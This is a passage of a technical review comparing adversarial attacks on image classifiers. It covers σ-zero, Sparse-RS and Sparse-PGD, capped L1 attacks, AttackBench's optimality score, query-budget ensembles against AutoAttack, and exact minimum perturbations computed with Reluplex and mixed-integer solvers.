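| Brendel-Bethge | 89 (0.7 s) | 16 (4.7 s) | 34 (5.3 s) | 7 (232 s) | 31 (178 s) |
| σ-zero | 9 (0.3 s) | 11 (0.7 s) | 32 (0.4 s) | 5 (1.2 s) | 23 (5.7 s) |

σ-zero needed the fewest changes on all five models and succeeded on every image. FMN missed 0.6% of the MNIST images, and VFGA missed up to 4.5%. σ-zero took up to twice as long as FMN but was far faster than Brendel-Bethge, which was its closest rival on four of the five models. EAD did badly because it minimises L1, and a low L1 norm is compatible with hundreds of small changes.

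With only 100 iterations, σ-zero still succeeded on every image, while FMN failed on 56% of the images for the L1-trained model and 85% for the MNIST model. But Brendel-Bethge, also run for 100 iterations, found slightly sparser perturbations than σ-zero on seven of the 18 models.

σ-zero's lead was smaller against fixed-budget attacks. The main competing attacks were Sparse-PGD, which learns a score for each pixel to decide which ones to change, and Sparse-RS, a random search that uses no gradients. Cinà, Villani and colleagues report that σ-zero won in 17 of 18 configurations, but their tables show more exceptions. With a budget of 24 values, a competing attack was ahead on five of the 12 MNIST and CIFAR-10 models, though always by less than one point. When every attack had five times as many steps, Sparse-RS beat σ-zero on Carmon2019 by 82.9% to 80.9%. σ-zero led clearly on ImageNet, for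 example by 12 points on XCiT with a budget of 100.

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) nevertheless ranks Sparse-PGD as the strongest white-box attack for a fixed budget of pixels. The results may differ because one comparison counts whole pixels and the other counts single colour values. The paper also describes a trade-off in Sparse-RS, whose random search isn't misled by bad gradients but wastes queries where a good gradient would help. With a budget of 50 pixels, Sparse-RS was 9.8 points behind Sparse-PGD on an ImageNet XCiT model.

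### Capping the largest change under L1

An L1 budget limits the total change but not how the attack distributes it, and L1 attacks tend to concentrate their changes. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat, 2026) tested whether this concentration is necessary.

Shirian and colleagues capped the size of each change in three L1 attacks: Auto-PGD, FMN and SLIDE, a gradient attack that updates only the entries with the largest gradients. They ran each attack on six ordinary models, two each for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, for a total of 18 settings. The caps ranged from 64/255 down to 2/255. For each setting, they selected the tightest cap at which the attack kept at least 95% of its uncapped success.

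The attacks enforced the cap at every step by projecting onto the set of perturbations that satisfy the budget, the cap and the pixel limits together. For example, a step might lead to changes of 0.9, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2 when the budget is 1 and the cap is 0.4.

| Method | Result | L1 |
|---|---|---|
| Budget only | (0.7, 0.2, 0.1, 0) | 1.0 |
| Budget only, then clip | (0.4, 0.2, 0.1, 0) | 0.7 |
| Budget and cap together | (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1) | 1.0 |

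Clipping afterwards leaves 30% of the budget unused. The joint projection gives that share to the other entries, and the attack can then improve the result in its next steps.

On a CIFAR-10 network with a cap of 16/255, Auto-PGD succeeded on 92% of images when the cap was applied during the search and on 47% when the perturbation was clipped afterwards. FMN's success rate fell from 92% to 4%. FMN's rate probably fell further because the attack stops right at the decision boundary, where removing almost any part of the perturbation restores the correct label.

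All 18 settings met the 95% rule with a cap of 32/255 or less. At the selected caps, the attacks kept a median of 97% of their success, and the median peak fell by 80%. The table shows some of the settings.

| Model | Attack | Cap | Success without cap | Success with cap | Fall in peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Auto-PGD | 16/255 | 96.0% | 92.7% | 80% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | SLIDE | 32/255 | 90.8% | 88.6% | 56% |
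| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | FMN | 2/255 | 92.2% | 89.9% | 90% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | Auto-PGD | 4/255 | 89.0% | 85.0% | 97% |
| ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | Auto-PGD | 4/255 | 63.5% | 67.3% | 96% |

The 97% partly follows from the rule for choosing caps, which guarantees at least 95%. How tight the caps could be is more informative.

In the last row, the capped attack did better than the uncapped one. Every capped perturbation is also allowed without the cap, so the uncapped search must have missed some adversarial examples. At a cap of 32/255, the same attack reached 78.8%, so the 67.3% at the selected cap is only 85% of the best known result. In a similar case on ResNet-50, running Auto-PGD five times instead of once cut the capped version's advantage from four points to two. The measured retention therefore depends partly on how weak the uncapped attack was.

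Shirian and colleagues also checked that the capped attacks weren't just using less of the budget. For each successful capped perturbation on ResNet-50, they reran Auto-PGD without the cap but with exactly the same L1 norm. The median peak was 0.016 with the cap and 0.457 without it, so two perturbations of equal L1 size can differ almost thirtyfold in L∞.

A single norm is therefore a poor description of a perturbation. A perturbation with a small L1 distance can still change many pixels, as EAD's L0 counts show, or change some pixels a lot. The choice of norm also affects appearance. On ResNet-50, the cap of 4/255 lowered Auto-PGD's LPIPS distance, a learned measure of visual difference, by 68%, although Shirian and colleagues didn't test this with human viewers.

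Models trained to resist attacks varied much more. Across four such models, each attacked with Auto-PGD and SLIDE, the median selected cap was 64/255, compared with 8/255 for ordinary models. For XCiT models trained against L∞ attacks, none of the caps preserved 95% of Auto-PGD's success on either CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. These models are trained to resist small changes spread over the whole image, so an L1 attack may need a few large changes to fool them. On the same ImageNet model, SLIDE kept at least 95% of its success with a cap of 4/255, but it fooled the model on only 6% of images, about 44 in all, so losing three of them would have put it below 95%.

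## Comparing the attacks at equal cost and against exact minima

Papers that introduce an attack nearly always report that it beats its predecessors. Cinà and colleagues give several reasons to distrust these comparisons. Each paper uses its own models and test images, often leaving out recent defences. The attacks run with different amounts of computation. Some papers report accuracy at one chosen budget and others a median distance, so fixed-budget and minimum-norm attacks are measured on different scales. The rival attack may also be a reimplementation that differs from the original. For example, Carlini and Wagner's fivefold lead over DeepFool on CIFAR-10 shrank to 17% when Rony and colleagues repeated the comparison.

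### A shared query limit

AttackBench, which Cinà and colleagues built to fix this, runs every attack on the same models and images with at most 2,000 queries per image. A wrapper around the model enforces the limit without changing the attack's code. It counts forward and backward passes, and once the limit is reached, it returns the correct class and a gradient of zero, so the attack keeps running but can make no further progress.

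The wrapper also saves the closest adversarial example found in any iteration. Some implementations instead return the perturbation from the last iteration, which is a poor choice for an attack that keeps crossing the boundary.

Every implementation keeps its default settings, except that most versions of Carlini and Wagner's attack had to fit their search over c and their 10,000 iterations into the limit. Fixed-budget attacks are run at ten radii per image, which leaves about 200 queries, or 100 iterations, for each radius. Under L∞, the search starts at a radius of 1/255, doubles it until the attack succeeds or halves it until the attack fails, and then bisects.

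### The optimality score

The benchmark scores an attack by the area under its robustness-perturbation curve, compared with the area under the best curve known. To build the best curve, it takes for each image the smallest distance that any attack found. With A for the model's accuracy before any attack and ε₀ for the budget at which the best curve reaches zero, the score is

(A·ε₀ − area under the attack's curve) / (A·ε₀ − area under the best curve).

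An attack that matches the best distance on every image gets 100%, and one that finds nothing within ε₀ gets zero.

Suppose a model misclassifies one of five images without any attack, and two attacks find these distances for the other four:

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Attack B | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.6 | fails |
| Best known | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.2 |

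The best curve reaches zero at 1.2, so A·ε₀ is 0.8 × 1.2 = 0.96. The area under a curve is the sum of the distances, each capped at 1.2, divided by five. This area is 0.48 for the best curve, 0.52 for attack A and 0.50 for attack B, with B's failure counted as 1.2. Subtracting each area from 0.96 leaves 0.48, 0.44 and 0.46, so attack A scores 0.44/0.48, or 92%, and attack B scores 0.46/0.48, or 96%.

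Attack B gets the better score even though it fails on one image. The best known distance for that image is already 1.2, so the failure doesn't worsen its score. Because the score can hide failures in this way, it should be read alongside the success rate, and the benchmark reports both.

The published scores don't always match the formula. On the undefended CIFAR-10 model under L2, one library's version of Auto-PGD made a single forward pass and no backward pass. It succeeded on 5.2% of images, presumably the ones the model already got wrong. The formula gives such an attack a score of zero, but its published score is 66%. This casts doubt on the scores of attacks that often fail, though less on those of the top-scoring attacks, which succeed almost every time.

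### Leaders and laggards

Cinà and colleagues tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks, taken from the original code and six libraries. They ran the attacks on five CIFAR-10 models using the whole test set, and a smaller selection of attacks on four ImageNet models using 5,000 images. They report a total of 815 combinations, but the ones they list add up to 650.

The table shows the three highest average scores for each norm, as percentages. "Targeted Auto-PGD" aims for several wrong classes in turn and keeps the result closest to the original input.

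| Norm | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | σ-zero 98.4, FMN 85.3, VFGA 80.2 | σ-zero 99.8, FMN 87.5, VFGA 71.2 |
| L1 | PDPGD 93.2, Auto-PGD 90.9, FMN 90.4 | Auto-PGD 98.0, PDPGD 97.3, targeted Auto-PGD 94.8 |
| L2 | DDN 92.9, Auto-PGD 92.9, targeted Auto-PGD 92.2 | DDN 98.6, targeted Auto-PGD 98.1, iterative gradient 97.3 |
| L∞ | Targeted Auto-PGD 97.6, Auto-PGD 97.5, iterative gradient 94.6 | Targeted Auto-PGD 99.2, PDPGD 98.2, FMN 98.2 |

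Only L0 has a clear winner. Under L2 on CIFAR-10, the top five attacks lie within about two points of each other. Auto-PGD does well under three norms even though it needs a separate run for every radius. (σ-zero, DDN and FMN come partly from the people who built the benchmark. They left all the attacks' code alone and published the results.)

The lowest scores on CIFAR-10 reflect the software more than the methods. The Brendel-Bethge attack, one of the strongest in several earlier tests, averaged 31% under L2 and 32% under L∞. On the undefended model under L2, it made 634 forward passes and no backward passes, so it never got past its search for a starting point. On one defended model under L∞, it found starting points for most images and scored 91%. DeepFool's scores of 32% to 47% reveal more about the method, since DeepFool stops at the first boundary point it reaches.

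The choice of models matters a great deal too. One of the five CIFAR-10 models has an activation function that obscures its gradients without making it robust, and Cinà and colleagues included it on purpose. These are L2 scores on that model and on the undefended one:

| Attack | Undefended | Obscured gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD | 97.9 | 92.8 |
| DDN | 98.0 | 83.2 |
| ALMA | 98.9 | 37.6 |
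| FAB | 96.9 | 1.2 |
| DeepFool | 67.2 | 0.9 |

FAB still fooled the model with obscured gradients on 98% of images, but its perturbations were so large that it scored almost nothing. This result contradicts Croce and Hein's description of FAB as resistant to gradient masking in general. FAB averages 75% under L2 on CIFAR-10, but without this model it would average 94%, close to DDN's 95%. ALMA was first or tied for first on the undefended model and on one modern defence, but two weak results kept it out of the top five.

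Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack still performed well despite its age, scoring about 96% on the undefended model even when its search was limited to 2,000 queries. Their L∞ attack performed poorly. One version fooled a defended model on every image but scored only 0.6%, because nearly all of its perturbations were larger than ε₀.

### One attack, several implementations

Two versions of the same attack can differ by more than the best and the fifth-best attack do. These examples are all for L2:

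| Attack | Tested on | Higher score | Lower score |
|---|---|---|---|
| FMN | CIFAR-10, defended | 96.4 (original) | 48.0 (Foolbox) |
| Iterative gradient | CIFAR-10, undefended | 97.4 (Foolbox) | 34.2 (Adversarial Robustness Toolbox) |
| PGD | CIFAR-10, defended | 94.9 (TorchAttacks) | 29.4 (AdvLib) |
| DDN | CIFAR-10, another defence | 98.0 (AdvLib, "NQ") | 82.4 (AdvLib) |
| Auto-PGD | ImageNet, average | 95.9 (AdvLib) | 36.2 (original) |

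The Auto-PGD gap comes from a difference in default loss. The original code uses cross-entropy, while AdvLib uses the same rescaled logit margin as ALMA. Under L∞ on ImageNet, the same difference explains the gap between 97% and 39%. "NQ" presumably means "no quantisation", in which case the DDN row shows how much worse the attack does when it rounds every step to 256 brightness levels.

Other differences waste queries. Some versions of FAB and of Carlini and Wagner's attack compute the gradients of two logits in separate backward passes, when one pass through their difference would be enough. In every library except AdvLib, a fixed-budget attack must use the same radius for a whole batch, which slows a search over radii. On CIFAR-10 under L∞, the iterative gradient attack in Foolbox took more than twice as long as PGD in AdvLib, with the same number of passes.

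Cinà and colleagues also report five programming errors:

- The original Brendel-Bethge code crashes when its starting images don't fool the model.
- DeepFool in TorchAttacks crashes on a batch if a label equals the number of classes.
- FAB in TorchAttacks crashes under L1, because one function handles only L2 and L∞.
- JSMA in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox has no untargeted version.
- FMN in Foolbox crashes under L0 during the projection.

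The JSMA entry describes a missing feature rather than a bug. Users will notice a crash, but an implementation that runs to the end and returns perturbations that are too large makes a defence look stronger than it is.

### Spending one budget on several attacks

No single attack reached 100% on average, so a combination can do better. In July 2026 Scionis and colleagues worked out how to divide a fixed number of queries among several attacks. They used 20 defended CIFAR-10 models and 10 defended ImageNet models, with 1,000 images each. They chose the combinations using 17 models and tested them on the other 13.

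Their pool holds seven minimum-norm attacks, each covering some of the norms: FMN, DDN, APGDmin, ALMA, PDGD, PDPGD and σ-zero. For every attack, they ran a plain version, nine versions aimed at likely wrong classes and, where the attack allows it, five random restarts. They recorded the best distance after every ten queries, up to 1,000 queries per run.

A greedy procedure then builds the ensemble. Starting from zero queries, each step gives one run more queries, in multiples of 100, choosing the increase that raises the average optimality score most per added query. If one attack would bring the score to 90% for 1,000 queries and another would bring it to 80% for 200, the second goes first because it gains 0.4 points per query against 0.09. If the first attack would then add 12 points for 1,000 queries and a restart of the second would add 2 points for 100, the restart goes next. The procedure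 stops at 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 queries per image. Each larger ensemble contains the smaller ones, so a user can start with a small one and resume later.

This is how the 12,000 queries were divided:

| Norm | Adaptive radius | Multipliers | Sparse attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | FMN 300 | PDPGD 3,200 | σ-zero 8,500 |
| L1 | APGDmin 9,000, FMN 300 | PDPGD 2,700 | – |
| L2 | APGDmin 2,900 | PDGD 6,100, ALMA 3,000 | – |
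| L∞ | APGDmin 7,500, FMN 1,000 | PDPGD 3,500 | – |

Attacks that adjust a radius account for over 70% of the queries under L1 and L∞. Under L2, where the norm has a smooth gradient, attacks that adjust a penalty weight account for about three quarters. σ-zero, which uses a smooth count and a threshold, dominates under L0. PDPGD appears under L0, L1 and L∞, the three norms whose gradients cause problems, but under L∞ it appears only at 12,000 queries.

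The allocation gives DDN nothing under L2, even though DDN came first in both AttackBench rankings for that norm. This may be because DDN duplicates other attacks in the ensemble, and the mix of models was also different. The pool leaves out Carlini and Wagner's attack, DeepFool, FAB, Brendel-Bethge and EAD, so the allocation provides no evidence about them.

Restarts and targeted runs use between 72% and 85% of the 12,000 queries but improve the score little. On the held-out models, increasing the number of queries from 4,000 to 12,000 raised the mean score by 1.1 points under L1, 0.7 under L2 and 0.3 under L∞.

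### Against AutoAttack

AutoAttack is the usual test for defences, and the public leaderboard RobustBench uses it to rank defended models. It runs four attacks in sequence: Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, Auto-PGD with the rescaled margin, FAB, and Square, a random search that uses no gradients. It drops each image as soon as one attack fools the model, so the number of queries per image depends on how many images survive. On the held-out models under L∞, this number ranged from 192 to 6,691.

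AutoAttack tests a single radius and returns no distances. To compare whole curves, Scionis and colleagues ran it at ten radii per model and joined the points with straight lines. The table gives mean scores on the 13 held-out models, then the number of those models on which the 12,000-query ensemble matched or beat AutoAttack.

| Norm | AutoAttack | Ensemble, 4,000 | Ensemble, 12,000 | Whole curve | AutoAttack's usual radius |
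|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 97.8% | 97.8% | 98.9% | 13 of 13 | 10 of 13 |
| L2 | 97.1% | 98.8% | 99.6% | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 |
| L∞ | 99.2% | 99.3% | 99.6% | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 |

The ensemble has a real advantage under L2. At AutoAttack's usual radius, it lowered accuracy by 1.5 points more than AutoAttack on average, and on one ImageNet model it lowered accuracy from 20.3% to 15.5%. Under L∞, many of the differences in score are a few hundredths of a point, which linear interpolation between radii could easily produce. At the usual L∞ radius, AutoAttack was stronger by 0.2 points on average and used fewer queries, so someone who needs only the accuracy at that radius, and not the whole curve, has no reason to switch.

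The query count leaves out the queries used to choose the ensemble. For an attack with restarts, the 15 recorded runs can take 15,000 queries per image on each training model. Reusing the published ensembles avoids these queries. Scionis and colleagues also warn that their pool contains only gradient-based attacks, so it can't fairly test defences that hide their gradients.

### Rankings that depend on the radius

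At an L2 budget of 0.5, a CIFAR-10 model trained against L∞ attacks kept 70.3% accuracy, while one trained against L1, L2 and L∞ attacks together kept 58.9%. At larger budgets the order reverses. Under L∞, Scionis and colleagues found only one such reversal beyond the usual radius, on ImageNet. But over the full range of L∞ radii, all ten ImageNet models changed rank by at least two places.

They propose ranking defences by area instead. For each image they take the largest distance that any model in the set reached, which gives a curve for an ideal defence. A model's Defense Optimality Index is the area under its own curve divided by the area under the ideal one. The two CIFAR-10 models score almost the same, with 59.5% for the one trained against L∞ attacks and 60.4% for the other. But if only small perturbations are a realistic threat, the 11-point lead at 0.5 is a better guide than the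 area.

The norm changes the ranking even more. The best CIFAR-10 model under L∞, at 87.7%, is 16th of 20 under L2. A model trained against L1 attacks is first under L1, third under L0 and L2, and 16th under L∞.

A small ensemble of attacks is often enough to reject a new defence, because more queries can only lower the defence's curve. Scionis and colleagues treat the matter as settled when the new defence's curve at 4,000 queries already lies below an established model's curve at 12,000. This settles the measured comparison, but not quite which model is more robust, because the established model's true curve may also be lower than its measured one.

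### What the best known attack leaves out

In both studies, a score of 100% means only that an attack matched the best distances found by any attack in the pool. If every attack misses the same nearby adversarial example, the score doesn't change. In the five-image example, if the true minima were all 10% shorter than the best known distances, an attack with a perfect score would score only 94% against those minima.

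Finding the true minimum takes an exact solver, because certified lower bounds are too loose to replace one. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) compared such bounds with the distances PGD found on ten MNIST images. For networks with ordinary or adversarial training, the bounds were 1.5 to 5 times smaller than PGD's distances, and the comparison can't show whether the distances were too large or the bounds too small.

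### Exact minima with Reluplex

Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, compared the distances found by Carlini and Wagner's attack with the true minimum. Their solver, Reluplex, turns the network into linear constraints and splits the problem in two when it has to decide whether a ReLU is on or off. Given a radius, it either finds an adversarial example within that radius or proves that none exists. They started from the distance the attack had found and bisected until they knew the minimum to within 0.001.

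Reluplex handles linear constraints, so it suits L∞. For L1, each absolute value was written as |x| = ReLU(2x) − x, which adds one ReLU for each of the 784 pixels and slows the solver.

The network had fewer than 100 hidden units but classified MNIST digits with 97% accuracy. Ten images were each attacked towards all nine wrong classes, on this network and on a copy with adversarial training. The last column gives the average of the reductions in the individual cases.

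| Network and norm | Cases solved | Attack's mean distance | True mean minimum | Mean reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, L∞ | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
| Adversarially trained, L∞ | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |
| Ordinary, L1 | 6 of 90 | 1.94 | 1.73 | 34.9% |
| Adversarially trained, L1 | 64 of 90 | 6.44 | 6.36 | 6.3% |

Six cases are too few to make the 34.9% figure reliable. The solved cases are also not a random sample. On the ordinary network under L∞, the attack's mean distance was 0.042 for the solved cases and 0.063 for all 90, so the solver mostly finished in cases where an adversarial example was close.

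In many cases the attack did much worse than average, and the true minimum was 30% or 40% smaller than the perturbation it found. For one image of a 9, the gap ranged from 21% to 47% depending on the target class. Gradient descent had started in the wrong direction and settled in a local minimum. Carlini and colleagues found that a small initial step towards the true minimum was enough to correct the attack's direction, but small random steps hardly helped. This fits the modest improvement from restarts in the ensembles.

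The attack estimated the relative robustness of the two networks much more accurately than the robustness of either one. On the 35 L∞ cases solved for both networks, adversarial training raised the true mean minimum distance from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. The attack found mean distances of 0.042 and 0.18, a factor of 4.3. In seven of the 35 cases, training reduced the minimum distance, by an average of 13%.

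### Mixed-integer programming

Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, found minimum distances 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex. They give each ReLU a switch a that is either 0 or 1. If the input z of the unit lies between l and u, its output y must satisfy

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ z − l(1 − a).

These constraints force y = z when a = 1 and y = 0 when a = 0. A general-purpose solver can then search over the switches. The objective can be the L1, L2 or L∞ norm without adding more switches.

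The method is faster because it needs fewer switches. If a unit's input stays positive for every allowed perturbation, or stays negative for every one, the unit is always on or always off and needs no switch. Tjeng and colleagues first estimate l and u, the limits on a unit's input, with a quick method, and use a slower, tighter one only if the quick one can't show that the unit is always on or always off. They also compute these limits for the small ball around the image rather than for all possible images. Without this restriction, the mean time per image on one MNIST network rose from 3.5 seconds to 58.

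This method could handle networks of more than 100,000 ReLUs at a fixed radius. For one MNIST classifier at an L∞ budget of 0.1, it found adversarial examples for 4.38% of the test images and proved that none exist for the rest.

Finding the exact minimum is harder without a preset limit on the perturbation, because few units are then certain to be on or off. *Partition-based formulations for mixed-integer optimization of trained ReLU neural networks* (2021) computed exact L1 minima with a tighter formulation, but only the smaller MNIST networks were manageable.

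### Seven attacks against the exact answer

The largest of these comparisons is in Marro and Lombardi's *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (2023). They used the solver of Tjeng and colleagues on about 2,240 MNIST and 2,270 CIFAR-10 images, under L∞ only. For each dataset, they trained three small architectures in three ways, one ordinary and two adversarial. The whole project took about 45,000 core-hours.

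The researchers compared the exact minimum for each image with the closest adversarial example produced by any of six attacks or by random noise. The attacks were the fast gradient method, its iterative version, PGD, DeepFool, Carlini and Wagner's attack, and Brendel-Bethge.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Pool's mean distance above the true mean | 4.1% | 2.2% |
| The same with faster settings | 4.7% | 2.0% |
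| Images within one brightness level of the minimum | 80% | 98% |

The pool came closer to the exact minima than the single attack did in 2017, but the networks were different and the 2017 attacks were targeted, which is harder. Faster settings were almost as accurate and took about eight hours on one desktop computer.

On average over the networks, a straight line fitted to the pool's distances explained more than 99% of the variation in the true distances. Marro and Lombardi suggest using such a line to correct the attacks' overestimates. They released the examples found by the exact method and by the attacks as a dataset, UG100, so that others can test new attacks against the true minimum.

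The comparison leaves out the 12% of MNIST results and 16% of CIFAR-10 results for which the solver did not reach a proven optimum. The attacks may do worse on those cases. The networks were also far smaller than those in the benchmarks, with 2,000 to 80,000 parameters. With ordinary training, they classified only 48% to 56% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, while the undefended model in AttackBench gets about 95% right. Neither this comparison nor the one with Reluplex covers L2 or L0, so the 2% to 12% gaps under L∞ can't be assumed to hold for those norms.
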